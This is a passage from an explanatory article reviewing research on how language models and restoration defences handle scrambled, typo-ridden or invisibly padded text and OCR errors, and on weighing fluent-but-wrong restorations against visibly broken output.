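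Cao and colleagues also had the models answer multiple-choice questions about the news, because a low score might only mean that a model had not followed the instruction. GPT-4 answered 97.7% correctly from the original sentences and 93.4% from the scrambled ones. Llama-2-70b fell from 88.4% to 67.9%, so it did have trouble reading the scrambled text.

In a third condition, random letters replaced the original ones. GPT-4's accuracy was still 62.1% and Llama-2-70b's was 57.2%, presumably because the questions and the surviving numbers gave some clues. GPT-4 was much better at recovering the text when the letters were only out of order, leading by 25 points, but its lead was only 5 points when the original letters were gone.

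The scrambling also left numerals unchanged, which made the test easier. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of mathematics questions fell from 66.9% with clean text to 64.2% when every word was scrambled, while GPT-3.5-turbo's fell from 52.8% to 29.9%. An attack that also changed the numbers would probably have lowered GPT-4's accuracy much more.

GPT-4's output was still an average of 5.5 edits per sentence away from the original, despite a recovery rate of 95.9%, which is not the share of sentences restored. That is enough for a wrong name, although many of the edits may have been harmless changes to punctuation or spelling. Cao and colleagues did not report exact recovery or classify the remaining errors. When they scrambled only a fifth of the words, GPT-4's recovery rate was slightly lower, at 93.8%. There was less damage to undo, so any unnecessary changes to the intact words would have counted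 for more.

Some of this ability can come from training on similar damage. Cao and colleagues trained Llama-2-13b further on Wikipedia text containing some scrambled words, and its recovery rate on fully scrambled sentences rose from below zero to above that of the much larger Falcon-180b. Garg and Beck also found that further training on moderately corrupted text made models more tolerant of corruption. Knowledge of the attacks had similarly helped BERT-Defense.

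### Scrambled text in 2026

No one seems to have repeated this experiment with the leading models of 2026, but two related tests show that newer models still make such errors. In *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, Kang, He and colleagues (2026) asked twelve widely used models to restore the original order of scrambled material. When given no examples, the models, including frontier systems, often recovered less than 35% of the items. The task tests how well models recover order more than how well they read misspelt words in a sentence, so the figure is not directly comparable with GPT-4's.

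The other test involved DeepSeek-OCR, a model that transcribes text from images. According to *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?* (2026), it restored "ayreadl" to the original word, "already", but read "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected", which contains an x and a c that the input lacked. The model produced a word that was plausible in context instead of the one that fitted the letters, as BERT-Defense had done when it turned "access" into "space".

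### Invisible characters between the letters

Research on cheating in online exams comes closest to counting the two failures in large language models. In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every letter, space and punctuation mark of a problem. A student sees normal text on the screen, but copying it into a chatbot also copies the invisible characters. With one insertion per character, "the" reaches the model as six tokens, three of which are noise.

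This attack leaves all the original characters in order, and a short program could delete the added ones. It still greatly reduced the models' accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems.

| Model | Clean | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
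| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-30B, not thinking | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

A "thinking" model writes out extended reasoning before it answers. DeepSeek-Reasoner coped with an attack that left Llama3.1-70B with almost no performance, so better models can withstand heavier corruption before they fail.

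Splitting words into single letters explains only a little of the loss. When the researchers fed the problems to Qwen3-30B one letter at a time, without any noise, it still solved 91.4%. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) suggests that models can do this because they reassemble whole words internally from the letters. The noise characters seem to disrupt this process, and more so in long texts. When Zhuo and colleagues put an irrelevant introduction before each problem and added noise to both, Qwen3-30B's accuracy without thinking fell from 43.4% to 5.2% with the longest introduction.

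Some responses included a clean rewrite of the problem before the solution. Zhuo and colleagues sorted the responses into three groups: those with a correct rewrite, those with a rewrite that was wrong or left out something essential, and those with no rewrite. They then repeated the test with an instruction to remove the meaningless characters, and again with one worked example of a rewrite. The table covers the attack with one insertion per character. The figures in brackets show the share of each group with the right answer.

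| Model and prompt | Correct rewrite | Wrong or incomplete rewrite | No rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, no help | 22.4% (93%) | 44.9% (28%) | 32.7% (33%) |
| Qwen3-30B, instruction | 82.2% (76%) | 17.2% (28%) | 0.5% (0%) |
| Qwen3-30B, one example | 87.5% (85%) | 12.4% (40%) | 0.1% (0%) |
| Llama3.1-70B, no help | 0.2% (100%) | 4.8% (17%) | 95.1% (10%) |
| Llama3.1-70B, instruction | 2.6% (85%) | 24.1% (20%) | 73.3% (13%) |
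| Llama3.1-70B, one example | 50.9% (80%) | 49.1% (22%) | 0.0% |

Qwen3-30B was run without thinking. With no help, its most common response was a wrong or incomplete rewrite, which roughly matches a fluent but wrong restoration. Llama3.1-70B nearly always left the text unchanged and tried to answer anyway.

Zhuo and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B solved 49.6% of the problems it rewrote, correctly or not, and 33% of those it didn't, and they conclude that rewriting helps. After a faulty rewrite the model solved 28%, slightly fewer than with no rewrite, so the whole advantage comes from the correct rewrites.

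This small difference doesn't show that a faulty rewrite is worse than none. The groups depend on which problems the model rewrote, so they may differ in difficulty. Qwen3-30B also received its instructions in Chinese, and responses that went straight to a Chinese translation of the English problem were counted as "no rewrite". Some of the problems solved in that group may therefore have been restored correctly, but in Chinese.

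The rewriting instruction raised Qwen3-30B's overall accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and the example raised it to 78.8%, while faulty rewrites became less common. For Llama3.1-70B, the example raised accuracy from 10.0% to 50.8% but also increased the share of faulty rewrites from 4.8% to 49.1%. With the example, the model began restoring text it had previously left untouched, but about half of its restorations were wrong.

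The true share of faulty rewrites may be higher, because Zhuo and colleagues used Qwen3-30B itself to help sort the responses. The model fails on about 6% of clean problems, so if the rewrites marked as correct were correct, at most about 6% of all responses should contain such a rewrite followed by a wrong answer. With the instruction, 19.5% did. Either the instruction made the model worse at mathematics, or the sorting missed many faulty rewrites. The second seems more likely, since a changed number or a lost condition is easy to overlook in a well-written problem.

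The models also wrote their clean versions in whole words or large pieces of words, even when the worked example was split into single letters. Zhuo and colleagues take this as evidence that a model first works out roughly what the text means and then writes it out, rather than removing the noise character by character. This would also explain why the faulty rewrites are readable, since a model that generates words tends to produce real ones even when it makes mistakes. Errors by a program that deleted characters by rule would leave broken words.

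### When a model repairs its own prompt

Zhu and colleagues tested self-repair on much lighter damage, with one letter replaced or two swapped in a tenth of the words. In self-repair, the model corrects its prompt and then answers from the corrected version. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 problems from GSM8K and 100 from BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Some of the accuracies below are calculated from the paper's figures for the percentage of lost accuracy recovered.

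| Task and damage | Clean | Damaged | After self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ, neighbouring-key errors | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| BoolQ, swapped letters | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| GSM8K, neighbouring-key errors | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| GSM8K, swapped letters | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

On BoolQ, the model's repairs did six times as much harm as the typing errors. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the model rewriting parts of the passage needed to answer the question.

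That may be part of the explanation, but it can't easily account for an accuracy of 0.13. Guessing without the passage would give the right answer to about half of the yes-or-no questions. For accuracy to fall far below that, the rewritten passages would have to reverse the answer most of the time, or the model would have to stop giving answers that could be scored as yes or no. It might, for example, have lost the question during the rewrite or returned a corrected passage instead of an answer. The paper doesn't break down the errors, so the result shows that self-repair can ruin a task, but not how often it changed a passage's meaning.

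Zhu and colleagues also had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, do the rewriting. Accuracy on BoolQ with neighbouring-key errors rose from 0.72 to 0.80, about the same as on clean text (0.79). In the other three conditions it did not change. They conclude that the size of the rewriter is not the problem. For the mathematics problems this seems right, since neither kind of damage became less harmful. But the larger model did avoid the collapse on BoolQ, which suggests that size matters for how much harm a rewriter does, even where it doesn't bring back the lost accuracy. (The two experiments used different samples and prompts, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.)

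Warning the model that its input might contain typing errors did not help either. Accuracy fell by 4 to 15 points in all four conditions.

Putting back the exact original tokens returned accuracy to its clean level in all four models tested. This needs the clean text, so it isn't a usable defence, but it shows that a perfect restorer would have solved the problem.

### A wrong word or a visible fragment

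Zhu and colleagues' dictionary repairer restored about two-thirds of the damaged words, yet it did not significantly improve the models' accuracy. They explain this by arguing that a confident wrong word does more harm than the fragment it replaces:

> a fragment at least signals anomaly whereas a fluent substitution silently alters the semantics

The argument is plausible because a string like "porblem" is odd enough to suggest a typing error, and its letters still point to "problem". If a repairer replaces it with the wrong word, the model loses both clues. One of their experiments supports the idea that models use such clues to work out the original words. When the researchers made Llama-3.1-8B pay less attention to the tokens that looked out of place, its accuracy fell, by up to 31 points on GSM8K.

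But Zhu and colleagues did not test the claim directly. That would mean taking the same damaged word in the same problem, leaving it alone in one version and replacing it with a wrong word in another. What they measured was the net effect of many right repairs, some wrong ones and some words that the repairer missed. There are at least three other reasons why the net effect could be close to zero:

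- A repair can be right for most words and still leave most problems damaged. If a problem has five damaged words and each has a 70% chance of a correct repair, all five come out right only 17% of the time.
- The repairer could not fix numerals, and these caused many of the failures in mathematics.
- Each combination of model and task had only 100 problems, so a gain of a few points would not have been statistically significant.

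The repairer's false-repair rate of 22–25% is also ambiguous. Zhu and colleagues call it the detector's rate, so it may include intact words that the detector flagged by mistake, which would be over-correction, as well as damaged words that received the wrong replacement.

Another of their tests counts against the claim, at least in its general form, because misspelt words did far more harm than wrong words spelt correctly. They replaced a fifth of the words with real words that sound like them, as speech recognition software might, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95% to 94%. Swapping letters in only a tenth of the words reduced it to 79%.

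This is probably because a model can still recover the original word from a sound-alike. A model that has seen many people write "there" for "their" can correct for it. A false repair chosen for its spelling or frequency may have no such connection with the intended word. So the harm probably depends on whether the replacement keeps enough information to recover the original, not just on whether it is a real word.

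Altered numerals are the clearest case of a wrong word that keeps no trace of the original, since most problems state each quantity only once. Zhu and colleagues conclude that no program can detect such a change from the damaged text alone. This is slightly overstated, because a problem may contain other clues, such as a total that no longer adds up.

The position of the damage also matters. In a version of GSM8K with irrelevant sentences added to the problems, swapping letters in the relevant text lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while swapping letters in an irrelevant passage of equal length lowered it by 2.5. A restorer can therefore get most words right and still recover little accuracy if it misses the few that determine the answer.

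All the repair experiments used light corruption, with nine words in ten intact and a single error in each damaged word. Without repair, average accuracy across the four models and four tasks fell from 0.74 on clean prompts to below 0.40 when three words in ten were damaged, but Zhu and colleagues did not report self-repair at that level. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) includes a severe setting for typing errors and warns that this setting may remove information the task depends on. If so, a wrong answer does not show that the model restored the text badly.

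### Correcting scanned newspapers and books

Libraries face the same problem without an attacker. Optical character recognition (OCR) software, which turns scanned pages into text, makes many errors on old newspapers and books. Rescanning millions of pages would cost too much, so libraries have started to use language models to correct the existing text.

*ICDAR 2026 HIPE-OCRepair Competition on LLM-Assisted OCR Post-Correction for Historical Documents* (Ehrmann, Boros and colleagues, 2026) compared systems from four teams on 740 passages in English, French and German. The systems received the faulty text but not the page images. The main measure, which is close to edit distance, was the share of characters that were wrong, missing or added compared with a version checked by people. Leaving every passage unchanged gave an average error of 2.26%. The best system, built by the National Library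 of France and the company Mistral AI, reduced this to 0.50%.

In one part of the competition, the benefit depended on the amount of damage. The organisers took pages from 18th- and 19th-century German books and degraded some of the images before running OCR.

| Degradation of the images | Errors before correction | Errors after the best correction | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40% | 0.29% | 28% |
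| Moderate | 2.40% | 0.54% | 78% |
| Strong | 5.46% | 0.82% | 85% |

Each row covers a different set of 30 pages, and the version of the best system varied between rows, but the differences are too large for this to matter much. Ehrmann and colleagues report that gains were largest at moderate to high noise, while text with few errors tended to be over-corrected.

*A Comparative Evaluation of Digitization Pipelines for Historiographical Sources* (2026) gives an example of over-correction, in which a model changed the correct Latin word "possessores" to the Spanish "poseedores". The Spanish means much the same, so a reader might hardly notice, but a historian who searched for the Latin term would no longer find the passage. In that study, correction by language models did not consistently improve the scanned text.

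Averages can hide a few very bad rewrites, so the competition also had a preference score, the share of passages a system improved minus the share it made worse. One team used Qwen3-8B without further training and scored 0.595 on the French texts, which means it improved at least 59.5% of the passages. But its overall error was 1.85%, compared with 1.76% for text left unchanged, so the errors it added to some passages must have outweighed those it removed from others.

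Stronger models seem less likely to make a text worse when they restore it. *Improving Access to Historical Archives with Real-time RAG-based Systems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7 Max gave the largest and most stable improvements on old newspapers, while the smaller Qwen3 32B often made the text worse. On the output of one OCR program, Qwen3 32B raised the character error rate from 3.66% to 4.80%, mostly because it added text of its own.

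Training and output checks also help. The winning team in the competition trained its model on historical documents and artificially damaged text. It then used an automatic judge to flag suspicious corrections and had the model retry them up to three times, which reduced the share of flagged outputs from 42% to 6%. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026) similarly uses a separate step to accept or reject a model's edits.

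### Free rewriting on very degraded text

The competition's organisers removed every document with a character error rate above 15%, so "high noise" in their results is still fairly light. By comparison, the damage affected about 40% of the characters in the headline about China and audit records.

Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) trained OCRonos, a model for correcting scanned text, from Llama-3-8B to clean up a large collection of public-domain documents. Their paper, *Common Corpus*, briefly describes the model as generally conservative, since it rarely changes words that are right. On highly degraded input, however, it can act as "a synthetic rewriting tool rather than a strict corrector", writing a new text that resembles the old one.

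They give no figures for how often this happens or how bad the input has to be. But the example they print to show OCRonos working well appears to contain a small fluent error. The damaged passage is from a company's account of its insurance business, and almost all the damage is misplaced spaces, as in "Theguaran tees" and "morta litytables". It ends with "through are insurance program", which OCRonos changed to "through the insurance program", although the original word was probably "our".

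The original was almost certainly "through a reinsurance program", before the corruption moved the space after "a" two letters to the right. Reinsurance is insurance that an insurer buys for itself, so the original meant that the company passed some of its risk on to others. The restored version loses this meaning, but it reads well, and the rest of the passage is so well repaired that readers would have little reason to check the phrase. The corruption hadn't destroyed any information, because the letters of "a reinsurance" were all there and in order.

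Langlais and colleagues also mention that general models such as GPT-3.5 and Claude Haiku sometimes drifted into another language or script while correcting very noisy input. BERT-Defense could not have produced this failure, which is at least easy to notice. OCRonos was specially trained to avoid it, but occasionally repeats words instead.

### From light damage to heavy damage

These findings seem to conflict. Language models removed 85% of the errors from German books, yet a model that tried to repair a few typing errors in its own prompt did much worse than if it had left them alone. A simple calculation shows how both can happen. Let e be the share of words that are damaged, s the share of those that a restorer repairs correctly, and o the share of intact words that it wrongly changes. The share of wrong words after restoration is

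$$e(1-s)+(1-e)\,o$$

so restoration reduces the number of wrong words only if

$$e\,s>(1-e)\,o$$

Suppose a restorer repairs 80% of damaged words and spoils 1% of intact ones. If one word in five is damaged, the share of wrong words falls from 20% to 4.8%. If only one word in 200 is damaged, the share more than doubles, from 0.5% to about 1.1%. The restorer breaks even when 1.2% of words are damaged. It can therefore be very useful on a bad scan and harmful on a good one, which fits the pattern in the competition.

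Zhu and colleagues' typing errors are near the light end of this range. One wrong letter in every ten words is about 1.7% of characters, less than the average error in the competition's texts. There was little to gain from repair, and a small model with no special training could easily do more harm than good by rewriting intact text. The competition's winner did well on similar amounts of damage, but it was a larger model trained for this task.

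When the text is heavily corrupted, s falls because each damaged word has fewer intact neighbours, and a model that generates whole words will fill the gap with something plausible. This is presumably what OCRonos's developers saw. How much corruption it takes depends on the type of damage. GPT-4 restored sentences in which every word was scrambled, because the letters were still there, but no model can be relied on to recover a changed number, even when it is the only error in the text.

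The formula also counts every wrong word equally, whether it is a fragment, a near-synonym or the wrong amount of money. A restorer that replaces ten readable misspellings with nine correct words and one wrong number reduces the number of wrong words but can still do harm.

There is the least evidence on text in which most words are damaged and some of the information is gone, which is where BERT-Defense produced its most misleading sentences. The competition excluded such text, and the developers of OCRonos described what happens to it but did not measure it. Cao et al. and Zhuo et al. damaged every word but kept all the letters. Stronger models have clearly reduced failures when the original can still be recovered, but it is still unknown how often the best current models produce a fluent but wrong sentence when it can't.

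## What each failure does to the system behind the defence

The case for treating fluent wrong restorations as the more dangerous failure rests on three claims:

1. Someone can catch a failure only if something marks it.
2. Broken text carries such a mark, and fluent text doesn't.
3. People and automatic checks treat fluency as a sign that text is reliable.

A failure is visible if its output shows signs of damage, and silent if it doesn't. If all three claims hold, a person who reads "rsxrdeo" will ask what it meant, but "space to turn us over" will go unchallenged into a report or a decision. Each claim is partly true, but how much it matters depends on who or what reads the restored text.

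### Catching an error that leaves no mark

A reader can also catch an error by comparing the output with something else, so the first claim is too strong. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) found invented sentences in the output of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, by transcribing the same recordings twice. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first transcript added a sentence about softened butter, and the second added one about egg wash. Either addition would look normal in a recipe, but the difference between them shows that something is wrong. The method misses any invention that is the same in both transcripts.

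Comparing the output with the source can also work. In *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) asked 65 doctors who knew no Chinese whether they would give a patient hospital discharge instructions that Google Translate had translated into Chinese. The doctors who also saw the Chinese translated back into English were better at catching the most dangerous errors.

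A restoration defence could make it easy to compare the damaged text with the restored text, since both are in the same language. In the basic design, though, the downstream model receives only the restored text. Without the damaged text, a reader can catch a failure only if the restored text looks wrong.

### How often a wrong word looks wrong

Speech recognisers also combine evidence from a signal with the likelihood of different word sequences, so their errors give some idea of how often errors are silent. In *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) examined every error that a version of Whisper made on about five minutes of speech from each of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. They counted 1,341 errors, which affected around 10% of the transcripts, and 59% of the errors replaced one word or phrase with another.

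The substitutions lost the original meaning 88.5% of the time. Slightly more than half of those (54.4%) made no sense in context, such as "good monkey" for "Gurmukhi", the script used for Punjabi. The rest read normally, as when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that". About 40% of all substitutions were therefore errors that a reader couldn't detect from the text alone. A smaller group, 26.5%, also sounded like the original words, so even a person checking against the recording might miss them.

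So a system that favours plausible sentences still makes many visible errors, and context can expose others. Koenecke and colleagues point out that a reader could easily tell that "orchestra violence" should be "orchestra violins".

A silent failure can also be an omission. Harrington and colleagues could not make out 69 stretches of speech. The software produced text for 57 of them and left out the other 12 without marking the gaps. In one recording it skipped eleven seconds of intelligible speech, or around 50 words.

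Text seems to stay fluent even when its meaning is lost. *ELR-1000* (2025), a study of translation from endangered Indian languages, found that models consistently scored higher for fluency than for accuracy. Without extra context, Google's Gemini translated a star fruit and fish curry as a dish with bamboo shoot and fish. A reader who didn't know the original would have no reason to question the translation.

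Word-by-word restoration doesn't always leave visible errors. It can change "pan" to "pen", and it passes on 51 when the original number was 15. Both kinds of method therefore produce both kinds of failure, and the second claim is true only as a tendency.

### Trust in fluent text

In October 2017, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) cites this case as a reason to study how readers decide whether to trust a translation.

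They showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news passages, one after another, and presented them as the work of a single system. Respondents rated their trust in each passage and in the system, then read a human translation and rated both again. The first three passages and the last were good translations, and everyone saw the same ones. The fourth differed between three groups:

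- 29 people saw another good translation.
- 32 people saw a disfluent one, which was badly worded but kept more of the meaning.
- 28 people saw a misleading one, which read fairly well but said something different from the original.

In Martindale and Carpuat's study, average trust in the translation system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after readers saw the disfluent passage, and recovered after the next good one. It fell by only 0.21 after the misleading passage, which was not significantly different from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading passage to damage trust most, because readers would discover that it had fooled them. Trust in the misleading passage itself rose from 3.00 to 3.11 after people read the human version, though a change that small is probably chance.

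The result fits the third claim, but it is weak evidence. Martindale and Carpuat call the study a pilot, and it used only one passage for each kind of error. Half of the people who had understood all the good passages misunderstood the disfluent one, so readers may have lost trust because they couldn't follow it rather than because it was clumsy. The study didn't check whether the misled group had understood the human translation, and some may never have realised that they had been misled. The groups also differed beforehand, when 57% of the misleading group had a positive opinion of machine translation, compared with 31% of the disfluent group.

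The same two researchers later joined a larger study, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), in which 452 visitors to a language museum in Washington tried to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors read four of her messages in Spanish and in English translation. After each one, they chose which of two pictures showed the place she meant, and learned whether they were right. The second and third translations contained errors.

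Visitors noticed different errors depending on how much Spanish they knew. Those with good Spanish noticed every kind. Those with some Spanish, 353 of the 452 visitors, noticed awkward English, such as "Look at a bristle instrument in a showcase", but not fluent sentences with the wrong meaning. The third claim predicts this pattern. Visitors with no Spanish noticed neither kind, although other English speakers had spotted the awkward sentences in earlier checks. A visible mark may therefore not help a reader who doesn't know how to interpret it. But only 63 visitors had no Spanish, and they were spread over three versions of the test, so the study may have been too small to detect an effect in that group.

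Misleading translations also led visitors with little or no Spanish to choose the wrong picture more often, and the type of error made no significant difference to how confident they felt. Seeing the consequences reduced their willingness to use the translator again to 2.90 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.00 after meaning errors that didn't affect the choice and 2.81 after awkward English. These gaps are small, but they suggest that people react to a misleading translation once they see that it led them to a wrong choice, which nobody tells them in most real uses.

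Training doesn't solve the problem. Harrington and colleagues had extensive training in phonetics and corrected their transcripts one after another, but several errors still got through the first rounds. They think reading a wrong word influences what a person then hears in the recording. In a pilot study they cite, fewer than half of the reviewers corrected the wrong place names and pronouns.

Automatic checks have similar gaps. Mehandru and colleagues tested a program that estimates the quality of a translation without a correct version to compare it with. Bilingual doctors had judged that nine of the 28 translated sentences carried at least a moderate clinical risk. The program labelled two of the nine as consistent with the source and another five as keeping most of the meaning, but it gave its lowest label to the one sentence that the doctors considered life-threatening. Overall, the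 labels helped the doctors who saw them make better decisions.

In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) tested a program that highlights suspected errors. They asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether translated health guidance was safe to pass on to a neighbour. With the highlights, people decided correctly 64.7% of the time, which wasn't a significant improvement. When they saw the Spanish translated back into English, they were right 71.6% of the time. They did best, at 76.5%, with a table of questions answered once from the original and once from the translation. In most conditions, people were better at approving good translations than at rejecting bad ones.

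Neither study shows that fluency misled the programs, and some evidence suggests that automatic checks also overlook broken grammar. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language models in several languages, found them close to chance at judging whether a sentence was grammatical, and more likely to miss an error than to report one that wasn't there. Many of its test sentences contained subtle mistakes that native speakers often make, so the result is weak evidence about strings like "rsxrdeo", which a simple dictionary lookup would flag.

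The evidence therefore reasonably supports the third claim for people who can read the output and know a little about the source, but it is mixed for software and for people who know nothing about the source.

### Invented speech and altered digits

Two well-documented cases show what happens when clean-looking wrong text goes into use. Both are analogies, because nobody had attacked the input.

In April and May 2023, Koenecke and colleagues had Whisper transcribe 13,140 short recordings of people telling stories and describing pictures. Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 187 of the recordings, or 1.4%, Whisper added phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the others. When one person talked about a boy and an umbrella, Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings. In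 38% of the transcripts with invented text, that text included violence or sexual content, false details about people, or false signs of authority such as a made-up web address. Recordings with longer pauses were more likely to get invented text, probably because the model had to produce text from background noise.

When the researchers repeated the test in December 2023, after OpenAI had updated Whisper, only 12 of the 187 recordings still led to invented text. Services from five other companies produced no invented text from any of the 187, but the comparison is biased in their favour because the researchers had selected the recordings on which Whisper failed.

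Later tests used recordings with no speech, where the right transcript is blank. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which Whisper's large-v3 model produced text for 40.3% of such recordings. On a different set, Aparin, Popov and colleagues measured 86.9% for the same model and reduced this to 27.3% by adjusting its internal activity (*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, 2026). *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that four other speech recognisers also produced text for 25–36% of files containing only noise. These rates are far above 1.4% because the tests contain only the hardest case. The tests resemble heavy corruption, where the input contains little information and the system produces text anyway.

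The second case involved no language model. In 2013 the German computer scientist David Kriesel found that some Xerox machines changed numbers in the documents they scanned. ITPro's *Xerox rushes to patch number swapping scanning flaw* describes sixes turning into eights, and a room measurement on a building plan changing from 21.11 to 14.13 metres. The machines saved space by storing small patches of the image and reusing them wherever another patch looked similar. If the software matched the wrong patches, the copy showed a clear digit that wasn't in the original. Ordinary poor compression would have blurred the digit, and a reader would have known to check it.

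In *Conference call with Xerox*, Kriesel recalled telling a Xerox engineer that if he claimed such a scan was wrong, nobody could use the scan to prove otherwise. The engineer agreed. The machines' web interface included a small warning about character substitution, but many customers had missed it, and Xerox's own support staff didn't know about the problem. Xerox first said the factory settings were safe, but according to Slashdot's *Xerox Confirms To David Kriesel Number Mangling Occuring On Factory Settings*, Kriesel then reproduced the fault on those settings. He argued that Xerox should either remove this kind of compression or both make users dismiss a notice for every scan and watermark the file, so that later readers would see the warning too.

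### When broken text is no safer

The argument so far depends on somebody reading the output and responding to strange words. A classifier can't do this, because it computes a label from whatever text it receives. It gives "to long dogs ring in sm gras" a label, just as it does for "to the dogs running in the grass". Unless the developer adds a program to detect and handle unknown words, the classifier will process a visible failure just as it does a silent one.

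An untouched word also passes the attack on to the downstream model, which receives the exact spelling the attacker chose to cause errors. A fluent wrong restoration at least removes that spelling, although the replacement may be just as harmful.

Word-by-word methods also make some false repairs that fit their sentences well enough to escape notice. In the restored headline about China, "essay" looks out of place only because so much else around it went wrong.

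The most important practical objection is that the fluent method restores more sentences completely correctly, as BERT-Defense generally did in Keller and colleagues' experiments. Comparing only the failures ignores the sentences that one method got right and the other got wrong. A silent error may be worse than a visible one, but a developer also has to know how much worse, and how many more sentences the fluent method gets right.

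### A break-even point

The damaged two-word message from earlier provides a simple example. A restorer that always returns "they leave" is right 40% of the time and silently wrong 60% of the time. One that always returns "she leave" is never right, but its error is always visible. Let S be the cost of a silent error and V the cost of a visible one, and suppose that a correct restoration costs nothing. The average cost per message is 0.6S for the fluent restorer and V for the other. The fluent one is cheaper if

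$$0.6\,S<V \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{S}{V}<\frac{1}{0.6}\approx 1.67$$

The fluent method is therefore better only if a silent error does less than 1.67 times as much harm as a visible one. For example, if a visible error takes up ten minutes of checking, a silent one has to take up less than about 17 minutes on average.

The limit on how harmful a silent error can be falls as the damage gets heavier. If the fluent method were silently wrong 10% of the time, a silent error could do up to ten times as much harm as a visible one before the method stopped being worthwhile. If it were silently wrong 90% of the time, the limit would be 1.11 times as much. Under very heavy damage, a fluent restorer therefore makes sense only where silent errors are hardly worse than visible ones.

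Real word-by-word methods sometimes succeed and sometimes fail silently. If the fluent method is silently wrong in a share s<sub>1</sub> of cases and visibly wrong in v<sub>1</sub>, and the alternative in s<sub>2</sub> and v<sub>2</sub>, the general condition is

$$\frac{S}{V}<\frac{v_2-v_1}{s_1-s_2}$$

as long as s<sub>1</sub> is larger than s<sub>2</sub>. The table keeps the fluent method at 60% silently wrong and 40% right, and varies the alternative. All the figures are invented.

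| Alternative: right | Silently wrong | Visibly wrong | Fluent method is cheaper if S/V is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.67 |
| 20% | 0% | 80% | 1.33 |
| 0% | 25% | 75% | 2.14 |
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| 0% | 60% | 40% | no limit |

The table also covers broken sentences that nobody notices. These may do as much harm as fluent wrong ones, so they belong in the "silently wrong" column. If people or software react to only 75% of the broken outputs, the limit rises from 1.67 to 2.14. If they react to 40% or fewer, the fluent method does less harm overall, however harmful silent errors are.

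The limit could instead be lower, because broken text may still be readable. A reader who works out what "regulafors" means loses nothing. If that happened with half of the broken outputs, the average loss from the word-by-word method would fall to V/2, and the limit would drop from 1.67 to 0.83. The fluent method would then be worthwhile only if a silent error caused a smaller loss than a visible one.

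No study has measured all these shares for a restoration defence, so we can't use the calculation to determine which method is better. But it shows what a developer would have to measure, and rough estimates of the harm each failure does are often enough to rule out one of the methods.

### A content filter

A filter for spam or abuse usually has a classifier behind the restorer, and nobody reads most of the messages, so broken grammar doesn't affect the outcome. The filter probably misses an abusive word if it reaches the classifier in an unfamiliar spelling, and also misses it if the restorer has replaced it with a harmless one. For missed abuse, the two failures therefore do about the same harm. S/V is close to 1, below the limit of 1.67, and the fluent method is preferable because it is right more often.

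For a filter, correct labels matter more than correct words. Pruthi and colleagues' neutral backoff, which replaces unrecognised words with a neutral word, protected classifiers well despite its word errors. An almost perfect restoration can lose the only abusive word in a message, and the filter may then label the message as harmless.

Fluent errors do more damage through false accusations. A restorer can turn a harmless misspelling into an insult or a threat, and a classifier will flag the result with no sign that the restorer supplied the word. Koenecke and colleagues describe the same risk for transcripts, where invented violent speech could lead an institution to flag someone who said nothing violent, or a spam detector to misclassify the speaker. They consider the risk greater for people with aphasia, whose speech is more likely to trigger invented text. For written text, the group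 at greater risk is probably people who misspell many words innocently, such as language learners or people with dyslexia.

Most messages are harmless, so even a small error rate can lead to many false flags. If a platform checks a million harmless messages a day and its restorer makes one in 10,000 look abusive, the platform wrongly flags 100 a day. A moderator who handles appeals needs to see the original message, because the restored version would seem to confirm the accusation.

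A developer can make broken text useful to a filter by counting the unrecognised words and sending messages with many of them to a moderator. This moves the system back towards the case where visible failures do less harm. It also sends more rare names, dialect words and accidental typing errors for review, and V then includes the moderators' time.

### A medical or legal record

In a record, unlike in a filter, people read the text, often much later and without the original. If they can see an error, they can spend a few minutes replaying a recording or calling the person who wrote the note. If they still can't find out what a word was, they at least know that it is missing.

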